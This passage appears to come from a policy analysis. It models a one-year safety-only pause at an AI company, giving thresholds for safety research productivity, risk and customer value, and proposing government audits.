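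One policy that could keep both promises is for the company to do only safety research for a year, then follow its original development path a year late. By then compute has quadrupled, so capabilities research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Below 57%, no policy can keep both promises.

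Such a plan could easily absorb a six-month dip in productivity to 78%, because it would lose only about 1.3 months of research. But it would fail if a lasting bottleneck held productivity below 57%. The government would therefore need evidence of which it was facing, such as regular audits of how many safety findings replicate and how much work each one took. If the audits showed no improvement after the first year, extending the slowdown might do little good, because existing models would remain in use and could still cause harm. In Gan's model of compute, slowing capabilities research by itself raises the total risk if safety research is less than about 16% as productive as assumed.
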